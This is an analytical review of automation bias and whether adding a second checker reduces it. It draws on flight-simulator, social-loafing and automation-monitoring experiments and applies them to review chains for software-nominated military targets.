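# Automation bias in two-person crews and layered review, from the flight deck to lethal targeting

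## What is automation bias, and why would a second person be expected to reduce it?

Automation bias is the habit of using a machine's output as a substitute for seeking and weighing information oneself. Psychologists began to study it in the early 1990s in simulated airline cockpits, where computers had taken over much of the navigation, fuel calculation and fault detection. Researchers have since documented it among radiologists reading mammograms and soldiers operating air defenses. The usual remedy is to add another person, such as a second pilot, a second inspector or someone else who must sign off. The extra person is worth the time and money only if they catch errors that the first one let through. Whether they do matters most in military targeting, where software now proposes people and buildings for attack and several officials approve each proposal in turn.

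### Two kinds of error

Much of the later literature starts from a 1998 study of pilots by Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and two colleagues. According to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), the study described automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". People who use cues this way make two kinds of error.

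A commission error is following a machine's wrong recommendation without checking it or despite contrary evidence. In a trial reported in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), pilots flew a simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Beforehand, the researchers reminded them that they had five other indicators of an engine fire. When the alerting system falsely indicated an engine fire, nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

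The targeting equivalent happened in Iraq in 2003, when US Army Patriot missile batteries fired on a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, point out that in some of that year's friendly-fire incidents the Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, which requires a person to order the engagement. In those cases, a person ordered the engagement of a track that the system had wrongly identified.

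An omission error occurs when a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. Jovchevski and colleagues give the example of an aircraft on autopilot that drifts from its planned altitude. No alert sounds, and the pilot does not notice that the altimeter no longer matches the flight plan. In a hypothetical targeting case, software meant to mark schools and hospitals near a proposed strike fails to mark a school, and an analyst approves the target without opening the satellite image that plainly shows it.

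Jovchevski and colleagues also distinguish a weak form of the bias, in which the person never consults the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which the person sees it and follows the machine anyway. A second person may be able to counter the weak form just by looking at the evidence, but to counter the strong form they must also believe the instrument over the computer and then persuade a colleague who has already decided otherwise. Both forms require that contrary evidence be available, so a pilot who obeys a wrong prompt with nothing to check it against has made a mistake but has not shown automation bias.

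Writers often conflate automation bias with complacency, a related idea. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both. They link complacency to multiple-task load, where manual work competes with the automated task for the operator's attention and monitoring suffers. Both experts and novices show complacency, and simple practice does not remove it. Automation bias appears when people make decisions with an imperfect aid, and it produces errors of both omission and commission. The concepts overlap most at the omission error, which a distracted monitor and an over-reliant decision-maker can both commit. Divided attention cannot fully explain automation bias, though, because a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, found it in people who had only one task, such as interpreting an electrocardiogram.

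### One person and a fallible aid

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) provides the standard measurement of what a person does alone. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They kept a moving target centered with a joystick, watched a set of gauges for readings in the red, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told this group that the aid was very reliable but could fail, and that the gauges and map were always right, so the students knew which to believe when the aid disagreed with them.

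Across the eight flights there were 100 events. On six of them the aid stayed silent when it should have spoken up, and on another six it gave a wrong instruction. Skitka, in *Automation*, her final report to NASA on the research program, gives the averages:

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong prompts followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | no prompts to follow |
| Unflagged events missed, of 6 | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
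| Correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses on all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The discussion in the NASA report gives accuracy on the unflagged events as 65 percent, which would mean that the students missed 35 percent. But the report also says they missed an average of 2.44 events out of six, or about 41 percent, which matches the error rate that Aviation Today took from the published article.

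The last two rows of the table show that the aid helped its users overall. With it, they gave about eleven more correct responses on the ordinary events and about six fewer on the twelve events where it failed, for a net gain of about five. Switching the aid off would lose that gain. Designers instead hope that a second person will recover some of the six lost responses while preserving the eleven gained.

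Users who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, and for commission errors the correlation was 0.66. Blind faith in the computer does not explain the result well, because users relied on the aid even though they underrated it. On average they thought it caught 81 percent of events, when it caught 94 percent. The aid did not measurably free up their attention either. Their tracking was no better than the other group's, and they found the session just as hard. Individuals also differed a good deal. Almost a quarter of the users followed all six wrong prompts, and one user followed none.

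The participants were undergraduates earning course credit on a simple task, and no one's life depended on the gauges, so the rates should not be applied to a cockpit or a command post. The false engine fire is some evidence that the tendency also occurs in professionals, because it misled pilots even after they were reminded how to check.

### The case for a second person

When Skitka's group moved from studying single users to two-person crews, they started with the common-sense expectation that a second person would help. Two people watching the same instruments would seem twice as likely to notice an event the aid has missed, and more likely to notice when its advice contradicts the gauges. Skitka also cites a 1920 experiment that gave reason for optimism. Floyd Allport asked people to write down word associations alone and in company, and 93 percent produced more in company, an effect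 psychologists call social facilitation. Robert Zajonc later proposed that the presence of others strengthens whatever response already dominates. On his theory, a colleague would make a vigilant person more vigilant, but would make someone who habitually trusts the computer more likely to keep trusting it.

The quantitative argument comes from engineering. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) traces it to John von Neumann, who in 1956 was trying to build reliable computers from unreliable vacuum tubes and saw that a system with duplicate parts could be more reliable than any of its parts. Duplication also let engineers calculate a reliability they could never have measured in a laboratory. If two parts fail independently, each with a probability of 0.0001 over some period, the probability that both fail is 0.0001 × 0.0001, or one in a hundred million.

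Human redundancy means giving two or more people the same checking task so that one catches what another misses. Its expected benefit comes from this multiplication. Suppose each of two reviewers misses one error in ten. Of 1,000 errors, the first reviewer lets 100 through. If the second reviewer is just as good on those 100 as on any others, ten get through. Together they miss one error in a hundred, and a third reviewer of the same kind would bring that down to one in a thousand. The rule predicts large gains even when reviewers are not very good. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) gives the example of an inspector who finds 70 percent of faulty components. Two such inspectors, if fully independent, would find 91 percent, and three would find 97.3 percent.

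Hospitals apply the same reasoning to drugs. *Independent Double Checks*, from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, starts from studies in which a second checker caught up to 95 percent of errors. If one dose in ten is wrong and the checker misses one wrong dose in twenty, one dose in 200 is still wrong when it reaches the patient. The same guidance also lists studies with far lower detection rates.

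Many fields besides medicine rely on a second person. Airliners carry two pilots, and in many screening programs two radiologists read each mammogram. On US Navy ships with the AEGIS air-defense system, several sailors help identify a radar track. Once its rules on high-risk systems take effect, the EU's AI Act will prohibit anyone from acting on a biometric identification by such a system unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. The provision, which the compliance firm Blue Note Logic reprints, allows exemptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum where other law treats the requirement as disproportionate.

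The multiplication needs two things to be true, and neither follows from putting a second name on a roster.

One assumption is that reviewers work as hard together as they do alone, because the one-in-ten figure describes a reviewer working alone. Psychologists have known for decades that people often put less effort into a task when they share the responsibility or credit for it, which is called social loafing. If each reviewer then misses three errors in ten instead of one, the pair misses nine in a hundred, hardly better than the ten in a hundred that one careful person would miss alone. NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed, apparently because switches had been installed upside down, even though more than 100 people had reviewed it. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that something like social loafing was behind the crash, but he offers this as a hunch,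 and we can't tell from the crash how hard any of the reviewers looked.

The other is independence, which means that one reviewer's miss doesn't make another's more likely. Downer's example of redundancy without independence is the Ariane 5 rocket of 1996. A number too large for the guidance software shut down the main computer, and the identical backup that took over failed on the same number milliseconds later. People are less alike than two copies of a program, but they can share a cause of failure too. *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA paper, shows that no amount of redundancy can push the probability of total failure below the probability of the common cause. With automation bias, the obvious candidate for that cause is the machine output that both people are looking at. Cymek adds that people who work redundantly usually know it, and that this knowledge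 by itself can change what they do. It can make them work harder or less hard, and experiments are needed to find out which.

### A chain of signatures

A sign-off chain is the sequence of people who must approve a target before anyone strikes it. A machine-nominated target is a person, object or place that software has proposed for attack. A simple chain for such a target might start with software that sifts communications, imagery or other sensor data and puts forward a name or a set of coordinates. An analyst then does the target vetting, which means checking whether the intelligence behind the proposal is accurate. A legal adviser considers whether the law of war permits the strike, and a commander authorizes it. The number of steps and the time each takes vary with the armed force and the urgency.

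The safety of such a chain depends on whether its three members check the intelligence independently. If the analyst, the lawyer and the commander all do so, and each misses one wrong nomination in ten, then of 1,000 wrong nominations one ends in a strike. If the lawyer and the commander work from the analyst's file and catch nothing that the analyst missed, 100 do, even though the organization chart and the three signatures on every target are the same.

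Time pressure can also weaken a chain of review. Jovchevski and colleagues cite evidence from the war in Gaza that Israeli analysts frequently approved targets from Lavender, a system that generated lists of potential targets, with minimal scrutiny and sometimes within seconds. They hesitate to call this automation bias. If the analysts could not reasonably have verified anything in the time they had, the resulting deaths were in their view due to wrongful use of the system, or even malicious misuse. A second analyst given the same few seconds could not have checked the targets any better.

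## What did the flight-deck experiments with two-person crews find?

The most direct test of a second person on a simulated flight deck found no measurable benefit. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Rosenblatt, 2000) compared students who used a fallible computer aid in pairs with students who used it alone. The rates at which the two groups followed wrong instructions and missed unannounced events did not differ measurably. Airline pilots made similar errors when they flew in crews, but those experiments had no matching group of pilots flying alone. The evidence against a benefit therefore comes largely from one experiment with students.

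### Students alone and in pairs

According to Skitka's report to NASA, the experiment used 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. They did the same task as the single users in the earlier experiment, with the same warning that the aid could be wrong, but flew four flights instead of eight. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions, so it failed about twice as often per flight.

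The experimenters randomly assigned one student in each pair to be the pilot and the other to be the co-pilot. Both learned all the tasks and were told that they were responsible for monitoring. Only the pilot used the joystick and pressed the buttons. The co-pilot also had to work through 75 two-digit multiplication problems, which stood in for the navigation and radio work of a real co-pilot.

The group tried two cheaper remedies at the same time, training and an on-screen reminder. The training came in three versions. Ordinary training told students that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges or the map, and a stricter version told them that they must. The third version also required students to check every instruction, and it explained automation bias, including what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. For half the participants, the word "Verify"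 appeared on the screen with each instruction from the aid.

On average, participants followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions and missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events. (A pair counts as one participant here, because only the pilot's button presses went into the score.) Neither the second person nor the reminder had a statistically significant effect on either kind of error. Training had no significant effect on the missed events, but it did change how often people followed wrong instructions:

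| Training | Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Told they could check | 3.84 (64%) | 1.61 |
| Told they must check | 3.31 (55%) | 2.12 |
| Told about automation bias, and that they must check | 2.59 (43%) | 1.72 |

The figure in the first row is close to the 65 percent for single users in the earlier experiment, which is some evidence that the task gives similar results with different groups of students. Students who had learned about the bias followed about a third fewer wrong instructions than those with ordinary training. Skitka told Aviation Today that there were no quick and easy answers for airlines, but that pointing out these errors during training was the most immediate step available.

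Skitka also reports that training about the bias worked better than the plain order to check. Her figures support this less well. Her test statistic, F, compares the differences between groups with the variation within them. She reports an F of 12.80, but if each kind of training had 32 participants, the averages and standard deviations in the table give only about 3.8. That is still enough to say that training made a difference, and the gap of 1.25 errors between the top and bottom rows is statistically significant, but the gap of 0.72 between the bottom two rows is not. Both of those groups were ordered to check, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the explanation and how much from the order.

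Omission errors were harder to reduce. Students trained on automation bias were told to keep watching the gauges when the aid was silent, but they did not miss significantly fewer events. An instruction from the aid gives people a cue to check, but when the aid is silent they have to keep watching unprompted for the whole flight.

### How large a benefit could the experiment have missed?

In the published abstract, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick describe teams and solo performers as "equally likely" to make both kinds of error. That claim is stronger than the statistics support, because a difference too small to reach significance may still be real. The NASA report also gives one average for everyone instead of separate averages for pairs and single students. We can still estimate roughly how large a benefit the experiment would have been likely to detect.

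Scores for wrong instructions had a standard deviation of 1.88. With 48 pairs and 48 single students, the difference between the two averages would vary by chance with a standard error of 1.88 × √(2/48), or about 0.38. Researchers usually consider an effect reliably detectable if the experiment would find it four times out of five. That requires a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors, which here is 1.1 errors out of six.

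Someone who follows 3.25 of six wrong instructions has a 54 percent chance of following any one of them. Suppose a second person has the same chance and judges independently, and either person can stop an error. The multiplication rule then predicts that both will let an error through 0.54 × 0.54, or 29 percent, of the time. That is about 1.8 errors out of six, so the second person would prevent about 1.5.

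| If the second person stopped | Errors left, of 6 | Errors prevented | Chance that the experiment would detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| one error in five | 2.6 | 0.65 | about 40% |
| one error in three | 2.2 | 1.1 | about 80% |
| 46% of errors (full independence) | 1.8 | 1.5 | about 97% |

If the members of each pair had checked fully independently, the experiment would almost certainly have detected it. The same calculation for omission errors gives a similar answer. Independent checkers would have missed about 0.6 events per pair instead of 1.85, a gap of 1.3, and the experiment could reliably detect a gap of 1.0.

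The experiment would probably have missed a modest benefit, such as co-pilots stopping one wrong instruction in five. To detect a benefit of that size reliably, Skitka's group would have needed about 130 pairs and 130 single students. Preventing a fifth of errors might well be worth a second salary if the errors are as serious as shutting down the wrong engine.

A difference of about 0.75 errors in either direction would have been significant, and the observed difference was not. The pairs in this sample therefore made at most about 0.75 fewer errors than the single students, and they may have made more errors. The true benefit of working in pairs could be somewhat larger than the benefit in the sample, which is only an estimate.

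Some of the assumptions in these calculations aren't easy to defend. I have treated 3.25 as the rate for a person alone, but it is an average over pairs and single students together.

If independent pairs had lowered that average, single students would have followed about 3.9 wrong instructions and pairs about 2.6, and the experiment would very probably have detected that gap too. The calculations also assume that all six wrong instructions were equally likely to be followed. If nearly everyone followed a few of them and hardly anyone followed the rest, a second person would help less, even if they judged independently.

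The assumptions about the co-pilot are shakier. The prediction of 1.8 errors assumes that the co-pilot notices as much as a student working alone, despite the multiplication problems, and can stop an error after noticing it. The result therefore counts against the combined assumption that two people check independently, equally well, and with equal power to intervene. It doesn't show which of these conditions wasn't met.

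### What the co-pilots could do about an error

When a gauge went into the red, it stayed there for only ten seconds before returning to normal. In that time, a co-pilot halfway through multiplying 47 by 68 had to look up, spot the gauge, and tell the pilot soon enough for the pilot to press the button.

The co-pilot may have had even less time to catch a wrong instruction from the aid. The experimenters recorded a commission error when the pilot followed the instruction, and the co-pilot could not cancel a button press, so a pilot who obeyed immediately gave the co-pilot no chance to object. Skitka's pairs had no confirmation step like the one airline procedures commonly require before an engine shutdown, when both pilots must confirm which engine they are about to shut down. That step gives the second pilot a moment to disagree before anything irreversible happens.

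Skitka does not report how many arithmetic problems the co-pilots solved or how often they warned the pilot. Either figure would help explain the errors. If the co-pilots rarely spoke up, they probably failed to notice the errors, either because the arithmetic took their attention or because they left the monitoring to the pilot, as social loafing would predict. If they often spoke up, they noticed the errors, but their warnings did not stop the pilots from pressing the button. These two failures call for different remedies, and the error counts cannot distinguish between them.

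The arithmetic is realistic in one way, since real co-pilots also have other work. But a co-pilot who is navigating or talking to air traffic control is still thinking about the aircraft and may come across a clue that something is wrong, which doing arithmetic would not reveal.

The use of students could have biased the result in either direction. The students had no experience of working as a crew and little at stake. Professional pilots train to call out problems and challenge each other, which should make a second pilot more useful. But they also work in a hierarchy, and a first officer may be more reluctant to contradict a captain than one student would be to contradict another.

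### Airline pilots and the wrong engine

Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, report an earlier, similar test that compared airline crews using a paper checklist during a simulated engine emergency with crews using one of two electronic versions. Degani and Palmer (1991), in *Electronic checklists*, describe what appears to be the same experiment, in which twelve crews from a major airline flew a routine trip of four short legs in a NASA simulator. One electronic version required the crew to acknowledge each item as they completed it. The other sensed what the crew had done and marked the items complete automatically.

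Mosier later retold the emergency from the captain's point of view. The aircraft has just left San Francisco and has probably hit birds. The left engine's fire light comes on briefly, an engine-fire message appears, and the screen shows the checklist for shutting that engine down. The left engine's readings worsen for a few moments and then recover. The right engine's readings are falling quickly, which suggests that it is more badly damaged, but none of the electronic aids indicates this. A captain who follows the checklist will shut down the less damaged engine and have to return to the airport on the other one.

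Aviation Today gives figures that seem to come from this experiment: 75 percent of crews with the self-marking checklist shut down an engine, compared with 25 percent of those with the paper one. If the twelve crews were divided evenly among the three checklists, these percentages represent three crews out of four and one out of four. A gap at least that wide would occur by chance almost half the time even if the checklists made no difference.

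Mosier and colleagues suggest more generally from the simulation that crews gather less information when a checklist encourages them to rely on its picture of the aircraft instead of the aircraft's own instruments, and also when they carry out the steps from memory. The experiment shows that a second pilot who can read the same gauges does not always stop a crew from shutting down an engine on the computer's advice. Because it did not test captains flying alone, it cannot show how many more would have done so by themselves.

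Skitka's group later used the same dilemma to study the thinking behind people's errors. Seventy students read that a flight computer reported a fire in engine 1, while the gauges showed engine 1 running normally and engine 2 failing. They made 18 choices about which engine to turn off. The researchers varied the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges, and the distance to the nearest airport, across these choices. Scores could range from −1 for a student who always sided with the gauges to +1 for one who always sided with the computer.

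The average was 0.01, almost exactly neutral, though some individuals leaned toward the computer and others toward the gauges. When one source was more reliable than the other, the great majority of students chose it, however far away the airport was. Skitka takes this as evidence that people who make commission errors have usually acted before looking at the gauges, rather than considering them and dismissing them.

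If she is right, most commission errors are the weak form of the bias, which a second person could counter just by reading out the gauges. But the scenario was an easy test, because it put the conflicting evidence in front of the students and told them how far to trust each source. In the simulator, somebody had to find the conflict first, and the student co-pilots didn't find it often enough, or report it soon enough, to make a measurable difference.

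### Phantom memories and felt accountability

The false engine fire that misled nearly all the pilots in the opening example comes from a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka, Heers and Mark Burdick. The participants were professional pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens have replaced most of the dials. Afterwards, pilots explained shutting down the engine by listing other signs of fire they remembered seeing, which the simulator had not shown.

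Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, calls this phantom memory and links it to experience. A veteran pilot knows what an engine fire looks like on the displays and may "see" the expected pattern when only one piece of it is there. Mosier reports that phantom memory occurred again in a 2001 study of air crews, so flying with a colleague did not eliminate it.

Phantom memory makes any cross-check that consists of a question less reliable. A first officer who asks whether the captain has checked the engine temperature may get a sincere and confident yes even if the captain is mistaken. To be safe, the first officer has to look at the temperature. This may not fully apply during a flight, because the pilots gave their accounts afterward. They may have formed the false memory before they acted or filled it in later to make sense of what they had done.

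The 1998 study also tested whether pilots would check more if they had to answer for their use of the automation. Making them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But in an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Felt accountability, a person's own sense of having to answer for a decision regardless of the formal rules, may make pilots more careful. It is equally possible that careful pilots are more likely to say they feel accountable, and such an analysis can't distinguish between the two explanations.

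Mosier, Skitka and two other colleagues published the 2001 study as *Air crews and automation bias*. It was the professional counterpart of the student experiment, and Skitka reports that automation bias remained a problem in the two-person crews. The study therefore shows that a trained colleague does not eliminate automation bias. But the simulation had no comparable group of pilots flying alone, so the results cannot show how many errors, if any, the second crew member prevented.

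In a 2007 experiment that Mosier describes, pilots had to diagnose a problem from indicators that sometimes contradicted each other. When they noticed a conflict, they generally took longer, looked at more information and double-checked more of it. Under time pressure, they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and got the diagnosis wrong more often. A second pilot could help if the two divide the search and don't both read the same warning.

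### Which errors does a second pilot catch?

The experiments tested only what happens when a computer aid is wrong or silent. A second pilot is there for many other reasons, so the results do not contradict the reasonable view that a second person on the flight deck saves lives.

The plainest reason for having a second pilot is that the first may collapse. In a simulator study in the 1970s, captains pretended to lose consciousness during a landing, and nearly one first officer in four failed to take over. About three in four did take over, whereas a pilot flying alone would have had no backup.

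A second pilot also helps when there is too much for one person to do. Mosier mentions a United Airlines DC-10 that lost all its hydraulics in 1989, which left the crew to manage the aircraft without the systems they normally relied on. In such emergencies, one pilot can fly while another works through the checklists or talks to the ground. This benefit doesn't depend on either pilot catching the other's mistakes.

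A second pilot also catches some errors by looking at something else. Mosier notes that in a standard landing routine, one pilot watches the instruments while the other looks out of the window. She gives the example of a landing that is perfect according to the electronics, but with a truck stalled in the middle of the runway. The pilot looking outside will see the truck whatever the computer shows, so an instrument error need not mislead both pilots.

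A second pilot offers less protection when both pilots depend on the same display. In January 1992, an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg flew into a mountain several miles short of the airport. Its pilots apparently meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. They entered "–33", but the system was in a different mode, where that setting meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. Mosier points out that the two setups look very similar. The pilots confused two modes rather than following wrong advice, so the crash isn't a pure example of automation bias, but it shows how a crew can share a misunderstanding when the display makes the wrong setting look right.

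Accident files cannot show how many automation errors monitoring pilots catch on ordinary flights, because an error that the second pilot catches in time rarely leads to an accident. The files are not much more useful for studying the errors that crews miss. Investigators seldom have evidence of where the pilots were looking, and tend to infer poor monitoring from the fact that nobody noticed the crucial clue.

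A 2004 study of pilots' incident reports by Jacobson and Mosier found that pilots who reported equipment problems often described checking one indicator against another to reach a diagnosis. Pilots were less likely to describe this for traffic conflicts in good visibility, where they tended to react to what they saw. So pilots do report cross-checking in the situations where it would expose a false engine warning. But these reports are recollections, and the phantom memories suggest that some of the checks may not have happened.

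Regulators also have reason to ask what a second pilot contributes, because better automation has made it plausible to fly airliners with fewer people at the controls. In September 2024, researchers ran a study for EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. They examined workload, situational awareness and decision-making, both in normal operations and during failures, to identify hazards and qualitatively assess how safe such flights could be. Those measures are most relevant to whether one pilot can cope with the job. To measure how much a second pilot helps against automation bias, researchers would also have to give a false warning to pilots flying alone and in pairs, and let either member of a pair stop the response.

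## Do people check a machine less carefully when someone else is checking too?

In laboratory experiments since 2007, psychologists at the Technical University of Berlin have repeatedly found that people who share the job of checking an automated system check it less often, or find fewer of its mistakes, than people who do the job alone. In some experiments, two people together did not measurably outperform one. The effect of sharing the job shrank or disappeared when people expected someone to look at their individual results, and a study of trainee inspectors did not find this effect.

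Skitka counted her co-pilots' errors, so she could not tell whether they had stopped looking at the gauges. The Berlin study recorded checking directly, because the computer logged every reading that a participant opened.

### Shouting in company

*Many Hands Make Light the Work* (Latane, Williams and Harkins, 1979) introduced the term "social loafing." It begins with an old rope-pulling result, in which eight people pulling together managed only 49 percent of the sum of what they could pull separately. People who pull at slightly different moments waste some of their force, so this result doesn't prove that anyone slacked.

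To separate effort from coordination, the researchers asked groups of six students to shout as loudly as they could while wearing blindfolds and headphones. The headphones played a recording of six people shouting, so the students couldn't hear themselves or each other. On some trials, the researchers told a student that others were shouting with him when he was shouting alone. He had nobody to coordinate with, so any drop in volume had to come from reduced effort.

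Students shouted at 82 percent of their solo intensity when they thought one other person was shouting with them, and at 74 percent when they thought five others were. Most of the drop came with the first partner, which is the relevant case for a two-person check.

Latane and colleagues offered three possible reasons for the loafing. The students may have expected the others to slack and held back to keep things fair. They may have tried to make enough noise rather than as much as they could, though the researchers doubted this because every group had chorused "As loud as we can!" before it started. Or they may have felt that their own effort had less effect on what they got out of it. If a group of *n* people shares the credit equally and nobody can tell who did what, each member gets only 1/*n* of the reward for any extra effort but still bears all of the fatigue. If this last explanation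 is right, loafing should stop when experimenters measure and reward each person's output separately, even within a group. The Berlin researchers later tested a version of that prediction.

### How a partner changes the value of a check

In 1993 Steven Karau and Kipling Williams pooled 78 studies of social loafing and found it across many kinds of task. It was stronger when nobody could evaluate individual contributions and when the task meant little to the people doing it. People also loafed more if they expected a co-worker to do well, or if their own work duplicated someone else's.

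Karau and Williams explained this pattern with their collective effort model, which has prompted a great deal of further research, according to Karau's university, SIU (2020). The model holds that people work hard on a shared task only to the extent that they expect their effort to affect the group's result and expect that result to bring them something they value. These two factors multiply, so people make little effort if either is close to zero. Someone who cares a great deal about safety may still do little if they think their own check makes no difference.

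Having two people check a machine meets several of the conditions for social loafing. They deliberately duplicate each other's work, each usually has a competent partner, and often nobody records which of them looked.

Loafing should also be more tempting in checking than in shouting, because a check adds nothing if a partner catches the error anyway, while a shout adds to the noise whatever the others do. Suppose a machine is wrong once in 100 cases and a partner catches nine of every ten errors. A perfect checker working alone prevents an error once in 100 cases. With the partner, that checker prevents an error the partner would have missed only once in 1,000 cases. Each check takes the same effort, but its expected benefit is 90 percent lower, and it would be lower still with a more reliable partner.

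The model also allows for the opposite response, which psychologists call social compensation. People who care about the result and expect their partner to do poorly may work harder than they would alone, because more now depends on them. Telling someone that a colleague will also check could therefore raise or lower their effort, depending on what they think of the colleague.

### A simulated chemical plant

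*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) reports the most detailed measurements of how individuals and pairs check automation. Thirty-six participants, all but one of them students, spent 48 minutes in a simulated control room doing three jobs at once. They ordered chemicals, which required mental arithmetic, changed the fluid in two cooling vessels by opening and closing valves in the right order, and supervised an automated system that controlled a series of reaction chambers.

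On each of 144 trials, the system displayed a diagnosis, such as "temperature high", and the action it intended to take. Participants had learned that the system was quite reliable but not perfect. To cross-check a diagnosis fully, they had to click open the two raw readings behind it. They had five seconds to begin before the chamber disappeared from the screen, and each click gave them three more seconds.

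Participants in one group worked alone. The experimenters introduced each participant in the other group to a partner and told them that both would supervise the same automation, that only the team's performance would count, and that a trial checked by either partner would count for both. A partition separated the partners, who were not allowed to talk and could not see what the other had checked. The researchers combined each pair's records afterwards.

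| | Trials fully cross-checked, of 144 | Share of trials |
|---|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112.28 | 78% |
| One person with a partner | 84.56 | 59% |
| Both partners combined | 125.00 | 87% |
| Calculated: two people checking independently at the solo rate | 137 | 95% |

People with a partner checked about a quarter fewer trials than people working alone, a significant difference (p = .03). Together, the partners covered about 13 more trials than one person alone, but this difference was not significant (p = .18). Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing can fully cancel the reliability that a second person is meant to add.

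That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. The reported statistics imply a 95 percent confidence interval from about six fewer trials than a solo operator to about 31 more. That range includes both no gain and the gain of about 25 trials expected from two fully independent people.

Even this range is probably too narrow. The reported degrees of freedom, 1 and 34, imply that the comparison used 36 scores. If half the participants worked alone and half in pairs, there were only 27 scores, 18 from individuals and nine from teams. The researchers seem to have counted each team's score once per member, which makes the result look more precise than it is. So the experiment is better evidence that individuals eased off than that pairs gained nothing.

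The pairs probably fell short of 137 trials because each partner checked less, rather than because both tended to check the same trials. Two people who each checked 59 percent of trials independently would together cover about 83 percent, or 119 or 120 trials. The real pairs covered about five more than that, probably by luck, since the partners could not see each other's choices.

The difference between the groups also grew during the session. People with partners checked slightly less as time went on, while people working alone checked slightly more, perhaps because practice made their other jobs easier. Pairs were ahead for about the first eight minutes, and then the solo operators nearly caught up.

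The automation never made a mistake, so these numbers measure how often people checked, not how many failures they missed. Skipping the check of a correct diagnosis does no harm, and people can open two readings without thinking about them. The experimenters made the automation perfectly reliable because most real automation rarely fails, and they wanted participants to get as used to its being right as real operators do.

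Participants with a partner knew that they were not solely responsible for the monitoring. Yet they did not report feeling significantly less motivated or less accountable for the result than solo operators did, so a supervisor who relied on asking them would not have found out that they were checking less.

### Missed failures and individual feedback

Other experiments in the series included failures. In 2007 Domeinski, Wagner, Schoebel and Manzey found that people who believed they had a partner cross-checked less and had a higher risk of omission errors. But Cymek and colleagues point out that solo operators in the early experiments performed so close to the maximum that a pair had little room to do better, and that nobody directly compared a pair's combined performance with one person's.

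Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, tested individual feedback as a possible remedy. They randomly assigned 46 participants to monitor alone, with a partner, or with a partner and the knowledge that each person's monitoring would be tracked and reported back to them. Participants who had a partner but expected no feedback cross-checked significantly less than the other two groups and were more likely to miss unexpected failures. Expecting feedback reduced the effect.

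In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, Cymek (2018) reported two experiments that measured how often people checked the automation, how many failures they detected and how well pairs performed together. People who shared the job and expected only a team evaluation found 25 percent fewer automation failures than people working alone, and the two partners' combined results were no better than one person's. When people expected individual feedback, they checked and detected failures about as well as those working alone, and pairs then did better than one person.

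The feedback was due only after the session, so people checked better because they expected it, not because they learned from it. This is better evidence for the value of accountability than the pilots' reports of feeling accountable, because the Berlin experimenters decided who would expect feedback.

Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect, while expecting feedback brought the Berlin participants back to the solo level, but not clearly beyond it. These results may be compatible. If accountability mainly restores effort that people withdraw when they share a job, it would do little for pilots working alone.

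Whether a 25 percent loss cancels the benefit of a second person depends on how many failures people find alone. The table below assumes that each partner finds 25 percent fewer failures than they would alone, and that when one partner misses a failure, the other is no more likely to miss it.

| One person alone finds | Each loafing partner finds | The loafing pair finds | The pair would find without loafing |
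|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37.5% | 61% | 75% |
| 70% | 52.5% | 77% | 91% |
| 90% | 67.5% | 89% | 99% |
| 95% | 71% | 92% | 99.8% |

Two loafing people together find more failures than one diligent person, provided that a person working alone would find less than about 89 percent of them. Above that rate, an organization could catch fewer failures by pairing its checkers. A pair can also fail to beat one person below that rate if both partners tend to miss the same failures. Loafing alone would therefore not explain the result in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* unless the solo operators were finding roughly nine failures in ten.

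### When one check follows another

The partners in the chemical plant worked side by side, but in many real double checks one person finishes before the next begins. Cymek and Manzey tested that arrangement in 2022, in an experiment summarized in *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023). Two people inspected the quality of chemical products, one after the other, and the second could see how well the first had done. Once it became clear that the first person made almost no errors, the second checked less and less often, and so missed more of the defects that did get through than people who did the whole inspection alone.

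The collective effort model predicts that the second checker would be less careful, because they had learned from experience that another check would rarely change the result. They were right about most products, but not about the few that needed a second check.

Blind review, in which the second reviewer does not know what the first concluded, would keep the second from copying the first's conclusions or seeing over time that the first is almost always right. But its benefit may be limited. Partners in the chemical-plant experiment could not see each other's work, and they still checked a quarter less than people working alone, simply because they knew they had a partner.

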